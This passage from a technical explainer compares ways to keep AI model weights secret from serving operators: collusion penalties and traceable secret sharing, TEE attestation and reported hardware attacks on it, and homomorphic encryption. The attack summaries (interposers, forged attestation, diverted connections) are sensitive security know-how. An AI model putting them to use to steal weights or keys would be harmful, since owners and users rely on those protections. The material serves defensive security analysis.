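where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. At 0.99, a server values income from the next round at 99 per cent of the same income now.

With that level of patience, the reward has to be about 1 per cent of the secret's value if there are 10,000 servers, and 49.5 times its value if there are three. Even the figure for three servers assumes that users pick two of them at random. In three-party secret sharing, all three servers work on every request, so the same pairs always work together.

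A larger pool of servers is easy to arrange when they hold copies of a database that is not secret. It is harder when they hold shares of model weights, because few organisations have room for a terabyte or more of shares, and every additional server with shares of the same weights gives thieves another target.

The condition for a single secret applies to the weights, since two operators who have recovered a model gain nothing by recovering it again. Repeated collusion becomes a problem again when the owner releases a new model and gives it to the same three operators.

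### Fining an innocent operator

Gong and Kate, who helped develop that scheme, later studied secret sharing more generally with other colleagues. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) allows for some malicious servers, which ignore money and may act against their own interests. Under its first rule, the first server to prove that it knows the secret wins and all the others pay.

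If servers 1 and 2 pool their shares and server 1 reports it, this rule also fines server 3, which did nothing. In general, when any k of n servers can recover the secret, the rule can fine n − k innocent servers (here, 3 − 2 = 1).

If all three servers are rational, it should never come to this. A server that stays out collects its fee. One that colludes gains the value of the secret, V, and has an even chance of either collecting the fee and reward or paying the penalty. Colluding is therefore unprofitable if

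V + ½ × (fee + reward) − ½ × penalty < fee,

which is the same as

penalty + fee − reward > 2V.

For weights worth $1 billion, the penalty is again close to $2 billion, and every dollar of reward adds a dollar to it.

The rule relies on two rational colluders racing to report, so it tolerates at most k − 2 malicious servers, which is zero here. Suppose server 2 is malicious and does not care about the fine. Server 1 can collude with it, report without having to rush, and keep the weights, its deposit and any reward. Server 3 then loses about $2 billion for a theft it had no part in. It could refute a false report by proving that the reported data do not match the secret, but this report is true. Few companies would accept that much liability for what two others do.

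Model weights make such errors more likely, because copies exist outside the three servers. An operator that bought weights stolen from the owner's laboratory could report them as evidence of collusion and have the other two fined. The owner could also give the weights to one operator for this purpose. The scheme by Gong and colleagues discourages this by charging fees that exceed the reward. These fees would not be enough if the owner also received the fines, which would total nearly $4 billion.

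Another safeguard is meant for secrets that a server might partly know already. The owner also shares a random decoy, and a server that has not colluded cannot tell which of its shares belong to the real secret. This would not work for a model in use, because the servers know which shares they compute with.

### Why the reporter's identity is not enough

The second rule by Gong and colleagues uses the reports to work out who colluded, so it avoids fining innocent servers. This requires that the groups able to recover the secret not overlap too much. An arrangement is ω-trackable if any ω servers belong together to at most one of the smallest groups able to recover the secret. Once ω members of a group have reported, the rule can identify the others. The number ω must be smaller than k, or there would be nobody left to identify.

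With k = 2, ω can only be 1, so each server would have to belong to only one pair. The pairs in two-out-of-three sharing are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and server 1 belongs to the first two. Its report does not show whether its partner was server 2 or server 3. The share it obtained does not identify the partner either, because both of the other servers hold a copy.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in their model, no rule for such a scheme can deter collusion and also spare every innocent server. Suppose there are three servers, and server 1 colludes with server 2 and then reports the collusion. Server 1 could name its partner, but it could just as easily name server 3, and server 2 has no reason to confess. The rule therefore cannot fine server 2 or server 3, since either might be innocent. If it fines server 1, server 1 will not report, and if it fines nobody, the collusion goes unpunished.

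Changing the groups would solve this but has drawbacks. Four servers could form two pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so that a report from server 1 could implicate only server 2. But each pair would then have to run the model with a slower two-party method. Gong and colleagues also describe seven servers arranged in seven groups of three, in which any two servers belong to exactly one group. Two reports then identify the third colluder, but the deterrent works only if none of the seven servers is malicious.

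### Tracing a share that someone sells

An operator can also start collusion by offering its share to strangers. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises $100 for each share and promises that nobody can trace the sellers. Each seller first runs its share through a program that encrypts it or removes identifying marks. The buyer then uses a second program to recover the secret from the processed shares.

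Their scheme lets the owner identify a seller and produce evidence for a court. To prevent false accusations, the owner and each server create the server's share jointly, so the owner never sees all of it. The owner needs both programs and the disguised shares as evidence. It could get them if the buyer was secretly its agent or later sold them, or if the police seized them. The construction works only when recovering the secret takes at least four servers, which excludes two-out-of-three sharing.

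In *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), Boneh, Partap and Rotem consider corrupt servers that are too few to recover the secret themselves. These servers sell a program with their shares hidden inside, and a buyer who supplies the missing shares gets the secret. The owner can trace the sellers just by running the program on test inputs.

This example uses ordinary numbers and Shamir's method, which hides the secret as the height of a line at position 0. Suppose a server holds the point at position 3 with height 11 and hides it in a program. The owner feeds the program an invented point at position 1 with height 7, and the program returns 5 as the secret. If the owner raises the height to 9, the program returns 8. The output rose by 3 when the input rose by 2, a ratio of 1.5, and only a hidden point at position 3 gives that ratio. Each server's position is a random number from a very large range,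 so it identifies the seller. The shares are only twice as large as the secret.

Boneh and colleagues state that tracing is impossible once enough servers collude to recover the secret, because they can sell the secret itself. With two-out-of-three sharing, two operators are enough, so this scheme can trace only a single corrupt operator. Two operators who deal directly with each other also don't need to create a program that the owner could test.

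Tracing would also complicate the fast three-server protocol, because two servers hold each share. Making only the original shares traceable would not be enough. When Goyal and colleagues extended their scheme to servers that compute on shared data, they also had to make shares of the intermediate values traceable, because a server could otherwise sell those without being caught.

Later work has found weaknesses even in the detection of individual sellers. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that defeat all the earlier tracing methods, and presents stronger methods. Programs that remember earlier questions are even harder to trace, because they can change their behaviour during a test. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for such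 programs. *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) still concerns groups too small to recover the secret.

Tracing may still discourage parties from offering their shares to strangers, because a buyer could be the owner's agent.

### Making colluders leave evidence

Dziembowski and colleagues address collusion among enough servers to recover the secret, a case that tracing cannot cover. Signing every share would not reliably expose this collusion. A server that received another server's signed share would have evidence against the sender, but the sender can remove the signature first. Colluders can also use secure multi-party computation to obtain the secret, or only the part they want, without seeing each other's shares.

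In secret sharing with snitching, recovering the secret requires computing a huge number of hashes, which are short scrambled codes made from data. One machine can compute hashes very quickly, but several machines that hide their data from one another can compute them together only slowly. To recover the secret in a reasonable time, colluders have to let a machine work on readable data, which gives at least one of them evidence against another. That colluder can take the evidence to a judge, which may be a program that holds everyone's deposits. The scheme also protects an honest server from false evidence, even if the owner and all the other servers conspire against it.

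This suits sealed auction bids, which the servers store and open later. It conflicts with confidential serving, where the servers must jointly multiply by the weights for every word. The service could not run if they first had to complete a large amount of hashing that they could not do jointly. If they hold ordinary shares instead, two colluders can add them up to recover the weights without any hashing. Snitching could therefore protect a stored backup of the weights, but not the shares in use.

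Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to colluders who rely on a trusted third party, and removed the need for honest servers to compute hashes jointly. Their version still assumes that no large group of servers trust one another. If any two servers can recover the secret, that assumption fails when just two of them trust each other.

### Which colluders would be deterred

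The value of these measures depends on who wants the weights. The ratings below are rough judgments for a model served by three operators.

| Measure | Profit-seeking firm | Bribed employee | State | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and access logs | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Penalties that spare the first to report | Fairly strong | Indirect | Weak | None |
| Tracing of shares offered for sale | Weak | Moderate | None | None |
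| Snitching, for stored backups only | Moderate | Weak | None | None |

A firm has assets to lose and may doubt its partner, so a large penalty should deter it more than the other colluders. The amount is hard to set because the owner can only guess what the weights are worth to someone else. A company that would otherwise spend many billions to catch up might accept the risk of a $2 billion penalty.

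Bribed employees do not pay their employer's penalty. They weigh the bribe against the risk of dismissal and prison, so the penalty affects them mainly by giving the employer a reason to watch its staff. The owner could also offer employees a personal reward for reporting, which would give two bribed employees at different companies a reason to expose each other. A reward of a few million dollars is small compared with weights worth $1 billion. The owner would have to avoid paying people who staged a theft to report it.

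A state can reimburse the operators for their losses, forbid them to report collusion and shield them from lawsuits. If it can give orders to two of the three operators, their own interests hardly matter. Choosing operators under different governments therefore offers more protection than any fine.

An intruder has no deposit to lose, and the operators cannot report a theft they have not noticed. Logs stored outside the server help reveal a theft because the intruder cannot easily delete them. Heavy penalties could make matters worse, because an operator that discovers a break-in might keep quiet if it expects the owner to treat the incident as collusion. The owner would then lose the chance to refresh the shares before the intruder reached a second server. The contract should therefore punish concealment far more severely than the break-in.

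## Do protected hardware and homomorphic encryption need less trust?

A weight owner who cannot find three suitable operators can consider trusted execution environments (TEEs) or homomorphic encryption. Both let a single operator run the model, so there is no second operator to collude with. But a TEE requires trust in the chip's maker and in anyone with physical access to the machine, and homomorphic encryption requires deciding who keeps the key.

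### Releasing weights only to an approved program

With a TEE, the owner gives the operator an encrypted copy of the weights. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes this copy as inert until it reaches a verified TEE. The operator can duplicate the file, but the owner releases the decryption key only to a program the owner has approved.

In attestation, the processor computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software it loads. If the operator changed one line, for example to make the program write the weights to disk, the fingerprint would change. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint, and the vendor's certificates show that the signature came from a genuine chip.

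The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this exchange, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the steps:

1. The program inside the TEE asks a key broker, the server that controls the weights' decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
2. The CPU, and the GPU where the owner requires it, produce signed evidence that ties together the challenge, the fingerprint and an encryption key for this particular launch.
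3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only this launch can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The challenge prevents the operator from reusing an old statement, and the encryption key specific to that launch prevents the operator from reading the broker's reply in transit. The owner can withdraw access later if conditions change, but that does not recover weights already copied out of a broken TEE.

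OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. But its public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, uses synthetic evidence instead of signatures from real chips, and releases a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. As Pogorelec notes, passing them confirms only the code's logic, and a builder has to test the actual hardware separately.

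Once the program has the key, it decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model on ordinary numbers. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips protect weights, prompts and intermediate values in the CPU, in the GPU and on the links between them. Protection slows the model only slightly. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1 per cent extra delay on an H100 for a model with 32 billion weights and prompts of about 8,000 tokens.

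### What companies offer in late 2026

Apple, Google and Meta all run AI services of this kind, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The newer services for businesses mostly protect the customer's data.

OpenAI announced on 25 November that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a system that keeps prompts and responses encrypted inside isolated hardware so that OpenAI cannot read them. OpenAI owns the weights, so the system does not need to hide them from the company. A companion feature is meant to detect misuse in prompts that nobody may read. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, an automated system reviews the content, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

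Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began selling an encrypted version of its Model Vault service on 16 September at no extra charge. Cohere promises in its *Security Model* that neither it nor the cloud company can read prompts or responses. It does not make the same promise about weights, although the hardware it uses can protect them too.

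Anthropic has published a design that covers both, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. A small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them only to the AI chips. A key server gives the loader its keys only after attestation. The design is accompanied by a white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (June 2025), and Anthropic described the work as early research. Because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing, the company planned to keep relying on its cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines on a server. The design would therefore protect weights from many intruders, but not fully from the cloud company.

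| Service or design | Status | Prompts | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Private Inference | Customer tests | Hidden from OpenAI | No stated protection |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | On sale | Hidden from Cohere and the cloud company | No stated protection |
| Anthropic's design | Research | Protected | Protected, with some trust in the cloud company |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | Not its main purpose | Hidden from the operator |

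None of the four splits a model among three operators. The working systems based on secret sharing, such as Divvi Up and World's iris matching, do much simpler jobs.

### The people behind a TEE

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes the platform operator of a TEE responsible for keeping the service running, but gives it no access to readable weights or their keys. The protection does not cover physical attacks, flaws in the program inside the TEE, a corrupt administrator of the key-release service, or side channels, which are leaks through clues such as timing.

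The owner therefore has to trust several parties. The chip vendors must have designed the hardware correctly and kept their signing keys safe, because anyone with those keys could certify a fake TEE. The developers and reviewers of the program must not have left a way to extract the weights. If another company runs the key broker, the owner must trust that company too. Cohere also lists some closed-source firmware from the hardware and cloud companies, which attestation can identify but outsiders cannot inspect.

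Two incidents in November 2026 show how such a service can fail without any flaw in the chips. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that intruders reached a server at Phala, a company that sells TEE-based inference. The server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At a similar company, NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE. The software had an administrative route that required no password, and a second flaw let outside requests reach that route. The measurement records a program as it starts, so it would not reveal an attacker who takes over the approved program afterwards. If that program had been holding secret weights, the attacker could have read them.

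Publishing the code does not ensure that anyone finds such flaws in time. In August, outside reviewers had pointed out NEAR AI's missing password but did not find the steps that made it exploitable. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

Attestation also does not establish where a machine is. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that attackers could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one while the client's checks still succeeded. The team tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). If a weight owner sent its key over the diverted connection, the attackers could obtain it.

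### Attacks on server TEEs

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections in laboratories. Several of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The costs below cover parts or equipment, but not expertise.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What researchers achieved | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical access and a device costing under 50 euros | Extracted secrets from protected servers with older memory | Intel: out of scope |
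| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical access, control of the system software and under $1,000 of equipment | Extracted Intel attestation keys and passed Nvidia's attestation without protection | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Brief physical access, control of the host's software and $159 of parts | Read protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX; also interfered with protected machines on AMD | Researchers informed both vendors in advance |
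| Mior, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and an attached device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory and forged attestation on AMD | AMD firmware, with platform updates planned for December |
| Skyfall, November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key from an AMD test machine | AMD microcode, with platform updates planned for November |

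Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of Battering RAM and WireTap, a related attack by other researchers, at between $50 and $1,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of attack to the newer memory in current servers. The hardware they attacked had Intel's fully up-to-date status, so checking for updates would not have prevented the attack.

*DDRop* is more worrying for weight owners because the attacker can choose the program. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own virtual machine and gave it the measurement of a legitimate one. A key broker that accepted the resulting attestation would send the attacker the key to the weights. Intel's stricter memory mode prevents some of the paper's attacks, such as reading another customer's machine, but not this forgery. A broker can also demand attestation from the GPU, but Chuang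 and colleagues used an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own.

Mior and Skyfall are software attacks that work without opening the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior's memory attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, though the team tested only one processor and had modified its BIOS. Both attacks depend on flaws that AMD can repair. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another software attack, which extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. Anyone with that secret could sign attestation statements for software that the chip never ran.

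The weakness behind Battering RAM and TEE.fail is harder to fix. Server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that correcting this requires hardware changes. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept its position that its protection does not cover such physical attacks. According to Chuang and colleagues, AMD takes the same view, and users have to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

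For confidential serving, that position undermines much of the purpose. A guarded data centre keeps strangers away from the servers, but the owner wants to exclude the operator, who employs the guards and technicians and controls the hypervisor. A TEE still helps against an intruder on the network and against an employee who can log in but cannot open the machine. It also forces a dishonest operator to mount a deliberate attack instead of copying a file.

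Owners can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to a list of processors in buildings they trust. Chuang and colleagues report that some services were already introducing such lists. An attestation key stolen from an unlisted processor would then be useless, but the list would not protect against someone with access to an approved machine.

### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption does not depend on the operator's hardware for secrecy, because the operator never has the key. In a toy version, the user chooses a secret key of 1,001. To encrypt 3, the user adds a random multiple of 16 (here 16) and a random multiple of the key (here 7,007), and sends the total, 7,026. The operator multiplies it by a weight of 5 and returns 35,130. The user divides this by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 95, then divides 95 by 16 and keeps the remainder, 15, which is 5 × 3.

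The first remainder was 19 before the multiplication, so it has grown. If later steps pushed it past 1,001, it would wrap around and the answer would be wrong. Real schemes use much larger numbers and more complicated math, but they also accumulate such noise. For long calculations, they have to refresh the encrypted numbers occasionally, which is slow.

Belfort released Bel-0, a language model that works this way, on 30 November 2026. De Poorter (2026), Belfort's chief executive, reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, begins to answer within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second. De Poorter describes this as more than 20 times as fast as the best academic prototypes. A 300-token answer would take about two and a half minutes. That is far faster than the three-server system PUMA with a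 model of similar size, but PUMA ran on much weaker hardware and also hid the weights. Belfort calls Bel-0 a research preview, advises people to use only test data, and considers it better suited to summarising and classifying documents than to live conversation.

With Bel-0, only the user holds the key, so neither Belfort nor its cloud provider can read the prompt or the answer. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B are already public, so Bel-0 does not need to hide them.

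Other methods hide only the prompt, with less overhead. Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, use two servers that must not collude. Their protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, and the servers do no work beyond running the original model, but the weights must be public. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, keep the prompt in a TEE that the client controls and leave the weights on the cloud company's ordinary GPUs. The TEE adds random numbers to its data before the GPUs multiply it by the weights, then removes their effect from the result. Whoever runs the GPUs has the weights, so this method suits a laboratory that serves its own model.

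### Who would hold the key to the weights?

The owner could encrypt the weights as well. In the toy scheme, the weight 5 could become 5 + 32 + 4,004 = 4,041. The operator can then multiply 7,026 by 4,041 without being able to read either of the numbers they encrypt. The product leaves a remainder of 703 when divided by 1,001, and 703 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 16.

Both numbers have to be encrypted with the same key in this scheme, so whoever can decrypt the answer can also decrypt the weight. If the user holds the key, a user who obtained 4,041 from the operator could recover the 5. The operator could also open a user account to get a key. The weights would then stay confidential only if users and the operator did not collude, which is an unreliable assumption for a service open to the public.

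If the owner holds the decryption key, the operator can't recover the weights. The owner must then help decrypt every answer, and could read the prompts if it colluded with the operator. An owner who cares mainly about protecting the weights is better off with this arrangement than with three outside operators, if the speed is acceptable.

The owner and user could also divide the key among several organisations so that decryption requires all or most of them. This brings back a non-collusion assumption, but a less demanding one. The key holders decrypt only the results, so a university or non-profit without thousands of AI chips could take part. The group could also require every member's cooperation, which fast three-party sharing does not. This approach is slower because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work than multiplying an encrypted number by a readable weight, as Bel-0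 can do.

### Putting each share inside a TEE

The owner can also combine secret sharing with protected hardware. Each of the three operators runs its server in a TEE, and the owner releases each set of shares only to an approved program. An operator can't read even its own shares without breaking the hardware, so two operators who want the weights have to defeat two TEEs as well as collude. This also protects against someone getting two sets of shares without the operators' agreement, such as by stealing an administrator's password that works at two sites.

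For a rough estimate of the possible gain, suppose again that each operator has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking whatever it can read while the model is valuable, and that a TEE stops four out of five such leaks.

| Arrangement | Chance that the weights leak |
|---|---|
| One operator with a TEE | 1 per cent |
| Three operators without TEEs | 0.7 per cent |
| Three operators whose TEEs all fail together | 0.15 per cent |
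| Three operators whose TEEs fail independently | 0.03 per cent |

With these invented figures, a single TEE is almost as safe as three unprotected servers and far cheaper to run. Running each of the three servers in a TEE is much safer than either, but a weakness common to all three TEEs removes most of the added safety.

To reduce that risk, the three servers need chips from three different vendors, because a flaw that exposed two AMD servers would reveal the weights. Even then, the failures would not be fully independent. TEE.fail and DDRop both affected Intel and AMD, whose memory encryption involves similar compromises. The GPUs are another shared point of failure, since every service and test described above that names its GPUs uses Nvidia's.

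*CoVault* (De Viti, Sheff and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) uses this combination to solve the problem of distance between the parties. In its type of calculation, one pair of processor cores can fill a connection of several gigabits a second, so parties with 1,000 cores each would need several terabits a second. Only machines in the same data centre have such links. CoVault therefore puts independent parties in one data centre and runs each in a different vendor's TEE, to keep the data centre's owner from reading everyone's shares.

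The CoVault prototype has two parties and analyses personal data, for example to follow an epidemic. It protects against malicious parties, though its faster version can leak one bit. De Viti and colleagues estimate that a country of 80 million people, with nearly 12 billion new records a day, would need one pair of cores for every 30,000 people, or about 2,700 pairs. This is good evidence that the combination can handle large amounts of data, but CoVault's sorting and counting are very different from a language model's matrix products. Its parties also share a building, where one person could reach both kinds of hardware, and the interposer attacks have made that danger more realistic.

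Signal's system for recovering backup keys also spreads a secret over protected hardware from different manufacturers. A key is only a few dozen bytes long and users rarely need to recover it, so the extra work hardly matters. But serving a language model requires computing on the shares for every token, and adding protected hardware doesn't speed up that computation.

An owner could apply Signal's approach by splitting the key that unlocks the weights among several independent brokers, each of which checks the attestation before releasing its part to a single TEE. Anthropic was exploring something similar, in which other parties validate the code and run their own key servers. The model would run at nearly full speed, and no single broker could give the key away. But the complete weights would be in one machine, and anyone who broke its TEE could take them.

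| Approach | What must hold | Speed | Hidden from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-party secret sharing | No two servers' shares come together | 164 seconds per additional token in PUMA, with 7 billion weights | Weights and prompts |
| One TEE | The chips, program and key broker are sound, and nobody mounts a successful physical attack | Within about 1 per cent of normal for a large model and long prompts | Weights and prompts |
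| Homomorphic encryption of prompts | The encryption and the user's device are secure | About two tokens a second in Bel-0, with 8 billion weights | Prompts |
| Homomorphic encryption of prompts and weights | The key holders do not misuse the key or collude with the operator | Slower than encrypting only prompts | Weights and prompts |
| Three-party sharing in different vendors' TEEs | Nobody both obtains two servers' data and breaks two TEEs | No faster than three-party sharing | Weights and prompts |
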